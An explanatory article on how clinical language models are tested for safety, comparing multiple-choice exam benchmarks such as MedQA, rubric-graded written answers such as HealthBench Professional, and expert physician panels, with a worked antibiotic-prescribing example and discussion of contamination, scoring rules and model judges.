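# Expert panels and automated benchmarks in testing clinical language models for safety

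## Two ways to test a clinical language model

A clinical language model is a language model, general or specialised for medicine, that people use to answer medical questions or to advise on patient care. Some reach doctors through retrieval-based clinical tools, which look up medical literature and have a language model write the answer from it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use language models. Before a hospital or a regulator approves a clinical language model, someone has to judge whether its answers are safe, and testers mostly do this in one of two ways. An automated benchmark gives the model a fixed set of questions, and software computes the score. An expert panel is a group of qualified clinicians who grade the model's answers, usually without knowing which model wrote them.

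### One question in three forms

A family doctor sees a 78-year-old woman who has had burning and frequent urination for two days, with no fever. She takes ramipril and spironolactone for heart failure. Her eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter, was 38 ml/minute at her last blood test. The doctor asks a language model which antibiotic to prescribe.

This invented patient poses a real prescribing problem. NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, lists two first choices for a bladder infection in a woman who is not pregnant. One is nitrofurantoin, which it recommends only at an eGFR of 45 or more, with a narrow exception for resistant bacteria. The other is trimethoprim, which can raise the level of potassium in the blood and so disturb the heart's rhythm. Both of this woman's heart drugs can also raise potassium, but a doctor who read only the guideline's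 table might well prescribe trimethoprim anyway. *Trimethoprim use for urinary tract infection and risk of adverse outcomes* (Crellin, Mansfield and colleagues, 2018) uses the records of British patients aged 65 and over to estimate the risk. For those on spironolactone and a drug of ramipril's type, it estimates that prescribing trimethoprim instead of amoxicillin would result in 18 more cases of high potassium and 11 more hospital admissions for kidney injury per 1,000 infections. The better answer is therefore probably one of NICE's second choices, pivmecillinam or fosfomycin.

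An examiner could turn the case into a multiple-choice question by adding four options: (A) nitrofurantoin, (B) trimethoprim, (C) pivmecillinam, (D) ciprofloxacin. The correct answer is C. A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of such exam-style questions, each with one answer marked correct, and the score is the percentage the model gets right. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best known, MedQA, which is drawn from medical licensing exams. The format changes the doctor's question in two ways. The examiner has to leave out fosfomycin, because it would be a second right answer. The options also give the model the name pivmecillinam, which it might never have produced unprompted.

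In the second form, the model writes a free-text answer, and a marker checks it against a rubric. The rubric is a list of criteria that clinicians wrote for that question, and an answer earns or loses points for each one it meets. A rubric for the case might look like this (the points are made up for illustration).

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic that suits her kidney function, such as pivmecillinam or fosfomycin | +5 |
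| Explains the potassium risk of trimethoprim with her other drugs | +3 |
| Tells the doctor to check for fever or other signs of a kidney infection | +3 |
| Advises her to seek help if she gets worse or has not begun to improve within 48 hours | +4 |
| Recommends trimethoprim with no warning about potassium | −8 |
| Recommends nitrofurantoin with no mention of kidney function | −5 |

The one-word answer "pivmecillinam" gets full marks on the multiple-choice item but 5 points out of 15 here. An answer that recommends trimethoprim and gives sensible advice about fever and when to seek help, but doesn't mention potassium, scores −1. A clinician can do this marking, or testers can use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answer.

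For the third form, several doctors read the same written answer and grade it from their own knowledge. They may give it an absolute rating, which is a score on a fixed scale, for instance from "no possible harm" to "severe harm". Or they may make a pairwise comparison, in which they see two answers side by side and say which is better. The organisers have to decide which doctors to use. Specialty matching means giving each question to graders who practise in its field. Here that suggests family doctors, though a kidney specialist would also be a reasonable choice. One grader might accept trimethoprim as long as somebody rechecks the potassium within days, while another might call the same advice dangerous. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different graders give the same answer the same score.

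### What "safe" can mean

A claim that a model is safe can mean at least five things: its answers are correct, they recommend nothing harmful, they omit nothing essential, they state their uncertainty, or patients come to no harm. A reader who has only the model's answers can check some of these much better than others.

Correctness is the easiest to judge, provided that the question has an agreed answer. Medicine already has terms for harmful and missing recommendations. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety website, PSNet, divides errors into acts of commission ("doing something wrong") and acts of omission ("failing to do the right thing"). In a model's answer, an error of commission is an inappropriate or harmful recommendation, such as trimethoprim for this woman. An error of omission leaves out something the patient needed,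 such as the advice to come back if she gets worse.

A grader can usually identify an error of commission if the text includes the patient's kidney function and drug list. Omissions are harder to identify because someone must first decide what a good answer would have contained, either in a written list or in their head. Reducing one kind of error can also increase the other. A model that refuses to answer commits no errors of commission, so it would get a perfect safety score on a test that counted only those. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark built around omissions, therefore scores the two on separate scales and gives the worst omission grade only when the model refuses to engage with the person's situation.

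A grader can judge only part of how a model handles uncertainty from a single answer. Pivmecillinam is a penicillin, and the doctor in the example gave no information about allergies, so a careful answer would include the caveat that the advice assumes there are none. A grader can check for that caveat. To judge whether a model's expressed confidence is deserved, testers need many answers and need to know which of them were right.

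The text of a model's answer does not show whether the patient comes to harm. PSNet distinguishes an "error" from an "adverse event", which is an injury caused by medical care, and from a "near miss", which is an error that injures nobody because of luck or early detection. A doctor may ignore the model's bad advice, or a pharmacist may catch it, before the woman takes the drug. Even if everyone follows the advice, most patients will be fine. Crellin and colleagues estimate 18 extra cases of high potassium per 1,000 infections. If that is right, the choice of drug made no difference to whether more than 980 of those patients developed high potassium. They also found no higher odds of death with trimethoprim than with amoxicillin. So a clinician who rates an answer as harmful is predicting what would happen across a group of similar patients, and a trial with fifty patients would most likely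 not detect the harm.

A hospital can bring testing closer to patients through silent running, which means running the model on live cases without showing its output to the staff treating the patients. Testers can then compare the model's advice with what the doctors did and how the patients fared. Because the staff never see the advice, it cannot help or harm the patients, and whether it would have caused harm if followed remains a matter of judgement.

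### Source, grader and thing scored

The labels "automated" and "expert" conflate three separate decisions. Testers choose whether to take questions from exams, vignettes (short patient stories written for the purpose), or real queries and records. They choose whether an answer key, a model judge or a clinician grades the answers. They also choose whether the grade measures correctness, general quality, preference or harm.

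*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, by Bedi and colleagues, recorded the type of data used in each study separately from the dimension of evaluation. Of its 519 studies, 5% used real patient care data and 95.4% used accuracy as the main measure, according to totals cited in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025). A later and larger review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), covered 4,609 studies. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,048, or about 23%, used real patient data. Only 19 of those 1,048 were prospective randomised trials. The rise from 5% to 23% may partly reflect differences in what each review counted as real patient data, but in both reviews most studies did not use such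 data.

Each of the three decisions can be made independently of the other two. For example, a tester can write an answer key for a case from a real record, and a doctor can grade a model's free-text reply to an exam question. A tester who hires clinicians as graders must still decide what they will grade. In CLEVER, doctors compared answers blind for factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness, none of which is a rating of harm. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) used the MOOVE platform to collect clinicians' preferences between two answers, along with the same clinicians' scores of each answer for harmlessness and accuracy. In a substantial share of comparisons, the preferred answer's safety score was the same as or lower than the other's. A finding that doctors preferred one model therefore doesn't show that it is safer, and a hospital that wants to know about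 harm needs a separate measure of it.

Automated and expert testing are better understood as two ends of a range, because clinicians write most of the criteria that automated tests apply. Examiners write the answer key for a multiple-choice question. For the NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues had 29 physicians rate the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions in cases drawn from real consultations, and testers can now use those ratings to score any new model without a new panel. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues trained a model judge, PrecepTron, on scores that physicians had already given. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) supplies physicians' reference ratings for written answers in German, so testers can check a model judge against them before relying on it.

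| Test | Source of the questions | Grader | Thing scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Licensing exams and mock tests | Answer key | Correctness |
| NOHARM | Real questions from doctors to specialists | Software that applies physicians' ratings | Harm, by commission and omission |
| PrecepTron | Test cases and emergency department records | Model judge trained on physicians' scores | Quality of diagnosis and management |
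| CLEVER | Cases written by doctors | Doctors | Preference on three qualities |
| MOOVE | Vignettes and direct clinical questions | Clinicians | Preference and harm, separately |

The methods along this range differ mostly in when the clinicians do their work. With an answer key or a rubric, they finish before the model answers. The test is then easy to repeat on the next model, but the clinicians can only mark down mistakes they foresaw. Suppose an answer recommends pivmecillinam, meets every positive criterion in the rubric above, and then tells the doctor to stop the ramipril permanently. The rubric has no criterion for this mistake, so the answer still gets 15 out of 15. A doctor on a panel would very likely object, but somebody has to convene the panel again for every new model.

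### From exam questions to graded answers

Exam questions were an obvious place to start because they came with answers and Jin and colleagues could collect theirs from free online material. Their English set has 12,723 questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. The best system they tried in 2020 scored 36.7%. Two years later, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) reported in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* that Google's Flan-PaLM scored 67.6%, above the commonly quoted pass mark. They also had clinicians answer twelve questions about each of a set of written answers, including how likely and how serious any harm might be and whether anything was missing. The clinicians judged 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's written answers to be in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers by other clinicians. The panel may have caught problems that the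 answer key missed, but the two tests also used different questions. The answer key covered exam items, while the panel read replies to health questions from the public.

Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM that the same team adapted with examples from clinicians, reached 92.6% on the consensus question. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) added pairwise comparison when they tested its successor, Med-PaLM 2, in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. Physicians preferred the model's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria. The team also warned that exam benchmarks do not measure whether a model can give factual and safe answers to questions that need nuance. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA in May 2023, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 86.1%. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 96% in 2024, which left little room to distinguish strong models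 by their exam scores.

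## What a multiple-choice score measures

MedQA is one of four exam sets whose scores developers commonly publish, and the four test rather different things.

| Set | Where the questions come from | Questions usually scored | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | US licensing exams, real and mock | 1,273 | Four options |
| MedMCQA | Entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India | Up to 4,183 | Four options |
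| PubMedQA | Research papers with a question as their title | 500 | Yes, no or maybe |
| MMLU, medical part | Six subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge, from a general academic test | 1,089 | Four options |

### How the compilers chose the questions

For MedQA, Jin and colleagues removed duplicates, deleted one wrong option at random from each US question so that four remained, and set aside a random tenth of the questions for testing. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) was stricter, excluding questions with no best answer and any that needed an image or a table. It also used mock exams for training and real ones for testing, because exams tend to repeat similar questions. The answers to its official test questions are not public, so testers often use the development set instead, which is a second batch of real exam questions.

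*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) differs from the other benchmarks. Its questions come from the titles of research papers, such as whether statins before heart surgery prevent an irregular heartbeat. The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. Two annotators, one of whom could see the conclusion, set the answer key and dropped any question they could not agree on. A correct answer mostly means that the model reached the same conclusion as the paper, which is a different task from advising a doctor about a patient.

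Dropping disputed questions makes sense when a test needs an answer key, but it also removes cases on which competent doctors disagree. Doctors are especially likely to want advice on those cases.

### From a reply to a score

The tester gives the model a question and its options and asks for a reply in a set format, and a program then looks for the chosen letter. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 61 models, found in early runs that its program was marking correct answers wrong because of formatting. Small models and medically trained ones ignored the format most often, though even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph. The final program accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both, and tries to allow for negation, so that "not B" does not count as B.

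Testers also need a rule for replies that match no option. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, which used 200 German exam questions, reports that all three chatbots occasionally gave an answer not on the list. In *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm*, a study of questions about eye disease, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 refused to answer 2 of 120 questions. The researchers marked both as wrong, for a score of 49.2%. Leaving them out would have raised the score to 50.0%, a small change but larger than the current gap between the best models.

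The 95% confidence interval shows how far chance in the choice of questions could have moved a model's score. Suppose a model gets 487 of 500 right, or 97.4%, a score that appears in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* comparison covered in a later section. The Wilson interval suits scores near 100%. With p = 0.974, n = 500 and z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.9778 ± 0.0145) / 1.0077,

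or about 95.6% to 98.5%.

If a second model gets 480 right, or 96.0%, its interval runs from 93.9% to 97.4% and overlaps the first model's. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, and because both models answered the same questions, a paired test (McNemar's) is more sensitive. It uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models share 8 errors, the first alone misses 5 questions and the second alone misses 12. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, a tester would need roughly 1,360 questions, more than the whole MedQA test set.

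In two published studies, multiple-choice scores did not clearly separate the leading models. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese licensing exam, with no significant difference between any two. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models in September 2026. Their top four had overlapping intervals on MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets, which is a harder set of 303 questions written for exam revision.

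Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling further. All twelve models in the main group, out of fourteen tested, missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions. On 94 of those, at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the keys, and it classified 65 of the 107 as wrong, outdated or ambiguous, though no clinician confirmed this. On MedQA alone, all twelve models missed 12 of the 1,273 questions. At that rate, nearly every model would miss about five of the 13 questions that the 97.4% model got wrong, and the key is probably at fault in some of them.

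### What a high score does establish

A model that scores 94% on MedQA does far better than guessing, so it has a great deal of medical knowledge, or can at least recognise it. Lower down the scale, the differences are large enough to help in choosing a model. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, MedQA scores ranged from 67.5% to 94.7%. The choice between small models matters a lot to hospitals that can only use models running on their own computers, because patient data must not leave the building. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost the same size, scored 67.5%.

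The test is also cheap. Running all twelve models on all 3,076 questions cost $60.60 and took no clinician time. A tester can repeat the test whenever a supplier changes the model.

### Taking the right answer away

A model can pick the correct option without working through the case, for instance because the option looks like answers it has seen before. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) tested for this by replacing the right option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed each altered question and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. A model that had reasoned its way to the original answer should still be able to reject the three wrong ones.

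All six models did worse on the altered test. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. The test was small, and the interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points. No doctors took the altered test, so it's hard to say how much of the drop is specific to language models. The models may also have learned that "none of the above" is seldom the right answer in an exam, which would be a test-taking habit rather than a clinical weakness, but it's hard to attribute Llama-3.3-70B's 38-point drop to that alone.

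Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, repeated the experiment on 17 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2 Chat. They used MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of difficult real cases from the JAMA journals, and every model did worse on all three. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 Chat chose "None of the Above" only about half the time when that was the right answer. The rate fell to 25% when that option read "I don't know" and to 20% when it read "I need assistance". Asking the models to reason step by step helped only slightly on these cases.

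These failure rates are probably somewhat too high. Bedi and colleagues discarded 32 of their 100 questions after the clinician's check, presumably because many still had an acceptable answer among the remaining options. Guo and colleagues describe no such check, and when a question asks what to do next, the second-best option is often defensible. But I expect acceptable alternatives to explain only part of an error rate of about 50% in what was then a leading model.

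In the most recent study, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave their twelve models 2,576 questions without options and had a model judge compare each written answer with the key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest model without options, fell from about 90% to about 66%. The two models trained specially for medicine lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points. Models from the summer of 2026 therefore still depend on the options, although the fall does not reflect missing knowledge alone. For example, one MedQA question describes a man with the signs of motor neurone disease and asks which of the following is associated with the cause. The answer is a mutation in the SOD1 gene. Without the options, a model could give a good account of the disease, never mention that gene, and get no marks.

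Smaller changes to the options also affect scores. When Warner and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers in a small question set called M-ARC, Grok 4's score varied by 11 points between runs, compared with 2 points when the order was fixed. Shuffling had less effect on GPT-5.1, whose score varied by 5 points with shuffled answers and 3 points with a fixed order.

### Rewording the question and holding back facts

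Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lunardi and colleagues in which paraphrasing the questions in common benchmarks, not only medical ones, significantly lowered the scores of 34 models. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes a medical test called MedGuard, whose developers wrote sets of cases that differed only in the patient's sex, race or ethnicity and asked 16 models to predict the risk of death or the cost of care. The average score for consistency across race was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. A different prediction isn't always a mistake, since sex does affect the risk of some diseases. But the models did consistently better on ordinary medical knowledge questions than on MedGuard's safety measures, so anyone looking only at their exam scores would have had little warning of the problem.

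Exam questions also contain all the facts needed to answer them. AgentClinic, a benchmark from 2024, turns MedQA cases into consultations in which the model has to ask for the history and order the tests itself. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that diagnostic accuracy in this format can drop below a tenth of the original. That result is from older models, so the size of the drop has probably changed.

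A newer study by Rao and colleagues released information in stages. They gave 21 models 29 standard cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible diagnoses. Multiple-choice questions about diagnosis don't test that second skill because they supply the list.

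### Test questions in the training data

MedQA and MedMCQA have been on the internet for years, so a model may have been trained on their questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can only test for contamination indirectly.

Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four options and asked it to reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and the weakest model 9.3%. The models averaged 88.4% accuracy on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. If memory accounted for most of the score, the second figure should be much lower. When the models answered without the options, the gap was wider, at 62.9% against 48.4%. Some of the gap may exist because some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

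Another approach is to write new questions. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system that scored 73.0% on 100 new questions written by physicians, compared with an average of 75.1% on the public benchmarks. The paper concludes that this rules out inflation from memorised questions, but 100 questions are too few to show that. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 81%, so the result is compatible with a fall of ten points. Together, the two studies suggest that contamination raises exam scores somewhat but does not account for most of a system's score.

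Tools that search the web can also find the answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that a search agent called Tongyi Deep Research retrieved pages with the answer for nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions they used. It answered 97.5% of those questions correctly. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions.

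The effect on the overall score was smaller than these figures suggest. Web search raised Tongyi's MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%, but the model scored 90.2% on questions where the search results showed no sign of the benchmark, so much of the gain was probably genuine. Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%, which is still larger than the gaps between leading models. Anyone testing a retrieval-based clinical tool on public exam questions should log the pages it opens or block the sites that host the questions.

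### What the format cannot register

Even a secret, error-free exam would not measure several things that matter for safety, including how harmful each wrong answer is. For the 78-year-old woman with a bladder infection, a model loses one mark whether it chooses nitrofurantoin, which may not work well, or trimethoprim, which could put her in hospital. The 13 errors behind a score of 97.4% could all be harmless or all be dangerous.

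A multiple-choice score doesn't measure omissions either, because a one-letter reply has no room for advice on when to seek help. Models also get no credit for asking questions. If a model asks about penicillin allergy before recommending pivmecillinam, the scoring program finds no letter and marks the reply wrong.

A multiple-choice score can miss errors in anything the model writes beyond the letter. Suppose the model correctly answers "C" but adds a dose ten times too high. The program scores only the letter and awards the mark, although a doctor using the model would also see the dose.

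### The case for keeping exam scores

Defenders of these tests mainly argue that knowledge is necessary for safety, even if it isn't sufficient. A model that hasn't learned that spironolactone raises potassium cannot warn anyone about combining it with trimethoprim. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model is unsafe, even if a high score doesn't show that it is safe.

Multiple-choice scores may track general ability, at least across the full range of models. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared a larger and a smaller model from each of six developers. The larger models led by an average of 10.1 points with answer options and 13.4 without them, and the gap widened in all six pairs. The multiple-choice format had therefore understated a real difference between strong and weak models.

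Some evidence from real patients also supports the claim that the models have real diagnostic ability. Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, interviewed Adam Rodman, one of the researchers who compared OpenAI's o1 series with physicians on 76 cases from a Boston emergency department. The model matched or beat the physicians at each of three stages. Rodman therefore thinks the diagnostic performance of such models is not a product of tidy written cases. However, the comparison doesn't show that testers can use an exam score to determine which of two good models is better at diagnosis.

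Among good models, the ranking seems to depend on the format. In Warner and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the tasks that a program can check, most of them multiple-choice, but eighth of twelve on open-ended ones. Baichuan M3, a medical model, came eighth on the first set and third on the second. Only a test that measures harm can show whether exam scores correlate with it. A hospital can reasonably reject a model that scores 67% on MedQA, but if its three remaining candidates all score above 94%, it will need other evidence to choose between them.

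## Grading written answers automatically

Testers have to let a model write a full answer to find out whether it leaves out essential advice or includes a dangerous dose. Doctors can grade a few hundred of these answers, but for tens of thousands, testers have a model grade them against a rubric. The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, or just under ten per conversation.

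### From criteria to a score

For each criterion, the marker decides only whether the answer met it, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. OpenAI originally used its own GPT-4.1 as the judge. The score for one answer is then

points from all the criteria it met ÷ total of the positive points available.

Negative criteria reduce the numerator but not the denominator, so a single answer can score below zero. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations.

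In the earlier example of the 78-year-old woman with a bladder infection, if the clinicians had foreseen that a model might tell her doctor to stop the ramipril permanently, their rubric might have three criteria that add points and one that subtracts them (the points are again made up).

| Criterion | Points | Full answer with harmful advice | Safe but thin answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a suitable antibiotic | +10 | Met | Met |
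| Says when she should seek help | +7 | Met | Not met |
| Tells the doctor to check for fever | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Tells the doctor to stop ramipril permanently | −8 | Met | Not met |
| **Score** | | 14/22 = 64% | 10/22 = 45% |

The answer with the harmful advice scores 18 points higher than the thin one. Most doctors would probably prefer the thin one, since they can decide for themselves when to see the patient again. A heavier penalty would not fix this. Even at −10, the largest penalty on the scale in OpenAI's newer benchmark, the harmful answer would score 12/22, or 55%.

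Averaging over many answers further reduces the harm's effect on the score. A model that gives advice like this in one answer out of twenty, and is otherwise perfect, loses 8/22 of the marks on that answer but only 1.8 percentage points overall. A hospital that sees only the overall score of 98.2% could not tell whether the model was slightly incomplete everywhere or dangerous 5% of the time.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases, gives an answer no credit unless it covers enough of them. That rule targets thin answers, but an answer that covers nearly everything and includes one dangerous instruction could still pass. A stricter rule would fail any answer that met a criterion marked as dangerous. In the example, the scores would become 0% and 45%.

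PhysicianBench, a test in which models work in a simulated patient record, counts a case as passed only if the model passes every checkpoint. In *InclusionMed*, the InclusionMed Collaboration (2026) ran the test on 22 models, and its figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1 passed about 91% of the checkpoints but only 62% of the cases.

There is still a reasonable case for averaging. If failing one criterion meant failing the whole answer, a judge that raises false alarms would fail many good answers. Partial credit also makes it easier to tell models apart. The simplest remedy is to keep the average and separately report how many answers met at least one dangerous criterion.

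### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench scores at first differed widely between models. In OpenAI's 2025 results, GPT-4o scored 32.0% and o3 scored 59.8%. On the subset of criteria that at least two physicians had validated, the gap was only 4 points because both models scored near 90%. By autumn 2026, scores on the full benchmark were also close together. The InclusionMed Collaboration ran it on eight models of very different strength, from GPT-6 Astra to Grok 4.3, and dropped it because the standard deviation of their scores was no more than 4 points.

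In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for doctors. OpenMFM's review of the benchmark, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), describes how OpenAI built it. Physicians held conversations with the chatbot, some during their ordinary work and some to try to make it fail. Each physician wrote the rubric for their own conversation and rated the model's answer from 1 to 7. Other physicians then reviewed the task and settled any ambiguities, so at least three worked on each one. OpenAI kept 525 of the 15,079 candidate tasks, with difficult cases about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool. About a third of the tasks it kept come from the attempts to make the model fail.

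The scoring has changed too. GPT-5.4 is now the judge, and answers lose 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Without such a penalty, a model could gain points by mentioning as much as possible. But a model that gives the harmful ramipril advice described above in one answer out of twenty loses about as many points as a model whose answers all run 620 characters past 2,000.

OpenAI also asked physicians in the relevant specialties to write answers to the same tasks, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own, while the physicians scored 43.7. OpenMFM breaks the result down for 476 of the 525 tasks.

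| Type of task | Tasks | ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 alone | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a patient's care | 256 | 51.0 | About 51 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 142 | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 78 | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |

The product beat the bare model by 10.9 points, about 8 of which came from documentation. On advice about patients, which matters most for safety, it did no better than the bare model and led the physicians by 8 points (p = 0.025). A hospital that wants to use the model for advice should therefore rely on the first row, not the overall result.

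### What the selection does to comparisons

OpenAI deliberately chose difficult tasks, so a score of 59 does not mean that the model gets 41% of ordinary questions wrong. On typical questions from doctors' everyday use, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 69.0 and the physicians scored 55.7. The two were statistically tied on the difficult ones.

The selection also affects comparisons between developers, since "difficult" meant difficult for OpenAI's models. Two equally good models might each fail one question in ten, but on different questions. If a tester keeps only the questions the first model failed, the first scores zero and the second scores almost perfectly. OpenAI's selection was much milder, but it still puts OpenAI's own models at a disadvantage against a rival with different weaknesses. It probably also makes the physicians look a little better than they would on a random sample.

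OpenAI's part in writing the test, however, may favor its own models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example answers. The company turns their feedback into rubrics, which it uses to measure and improve its models. Even if no test question enters the training data, OpenAI's models may therefore learn what these physicians consider a good answer, while a rival's models have less opportunity to do so.

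Developers who train a model on rubrics have an advantage on tests that use them. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, using points from medical rubrics as the reward. On 500 heart-related questions from HealthBench, which uses a different set of rubrics, its accuracy rose from 36.2% to 50.2%, almost level with a model more than eight times its size. The gain may reflect more than test-taking skill, since a clinician who read the answers rated 61% as clinically acceptable and fewer than 2% as unsafe.

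Another weakness of the comparison with physicians is that a doctor replying to a colleague tends to leave out what the colleague already knows, and a rubric deducts points for that. OpenAI's later work suggests that these omissions don't fully explain the doctors' lower scores. In the June 2026 study, a separate panel of physicians compared over 3,500 answers by models and doctors, and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant higher than the doctors'. But OpenAI also ran that study, and its questions were representative health conversations, which may not resemble the questions doctors ask about their patients.

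### Scores of newer models

Scores on HealthBench Professional have risen since April. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 63.4% for the model of that name, 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%, lower than its predecessor. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself and used an answer from Claude Opus 5 whenever Anthropic's filters blocked a question to Fable 5.1, so the 58.1% partly reflects a different model's answers.

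The InclusionMed Collaboration ran the benchmark independently in November 2026, with eight answers to every question and the same GPT-5.4 judge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came first and second in all six named specialties. This confirms that OpenAI's lead did not come from running the test in a favourable way, but it cannot rule out an advantage from the rubrics or the judge, which were unchanged.

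The breakdown by type of task is more useful to a hospital than the overall ranking.

| Model | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Treatment planning | Patient communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.6 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.9 | 59.9 | 62.1 | 78.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.5 | 48.4 | 55.5 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 64.4 |
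| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.2 | 21.0 | 39.1 | 61.4 |

Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are less than 2 points apart on clinical decisions and 30 points apart on safety and ethics. Someone who saw only an average, or only the first column, would miss this. Some of the gap may come from providers' filters rather than bad advice. If a filter still blocked a question after ten retries, the question counted as a failure, and filters may well block questions about suicide or abuse more often than questions about antibiotics. A blocked question is also a problem for a doctor who needs an answer, but a different one from a dangerous recommendation.

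All ten top models did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. Most scored lowest on criteria about gathering information, such as asking for a missing fact before giving advice. Medical safety criteria made up only 9% of the 2,331 rubric items and checkpoints in the collaboration's analysis, so a model can improve a good deal on the other 91% without becoming any safer.

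### How closely model judges follow clinicians

Every score in the last two tables depends on GPT-5.4's marking. InclusionMed's 22 models alone produced 92,400 answers to HealthBench Professional, far too many for doctors to check. The usual substitute is to have doctors mark a sample and compare their marks with the automated ones.

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to grade answers in the original HealthBench, and it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Agreement can be much higher if the criteria are simple. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), an automated judge and trained annotators agreed on 95.37% of 3,864 rubric items. The items were meant to be statements that anyone could answer with yes or no, such as whether the response gives the patient's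 creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL, which is much easier to check than whether a treatment plan is appropriate.

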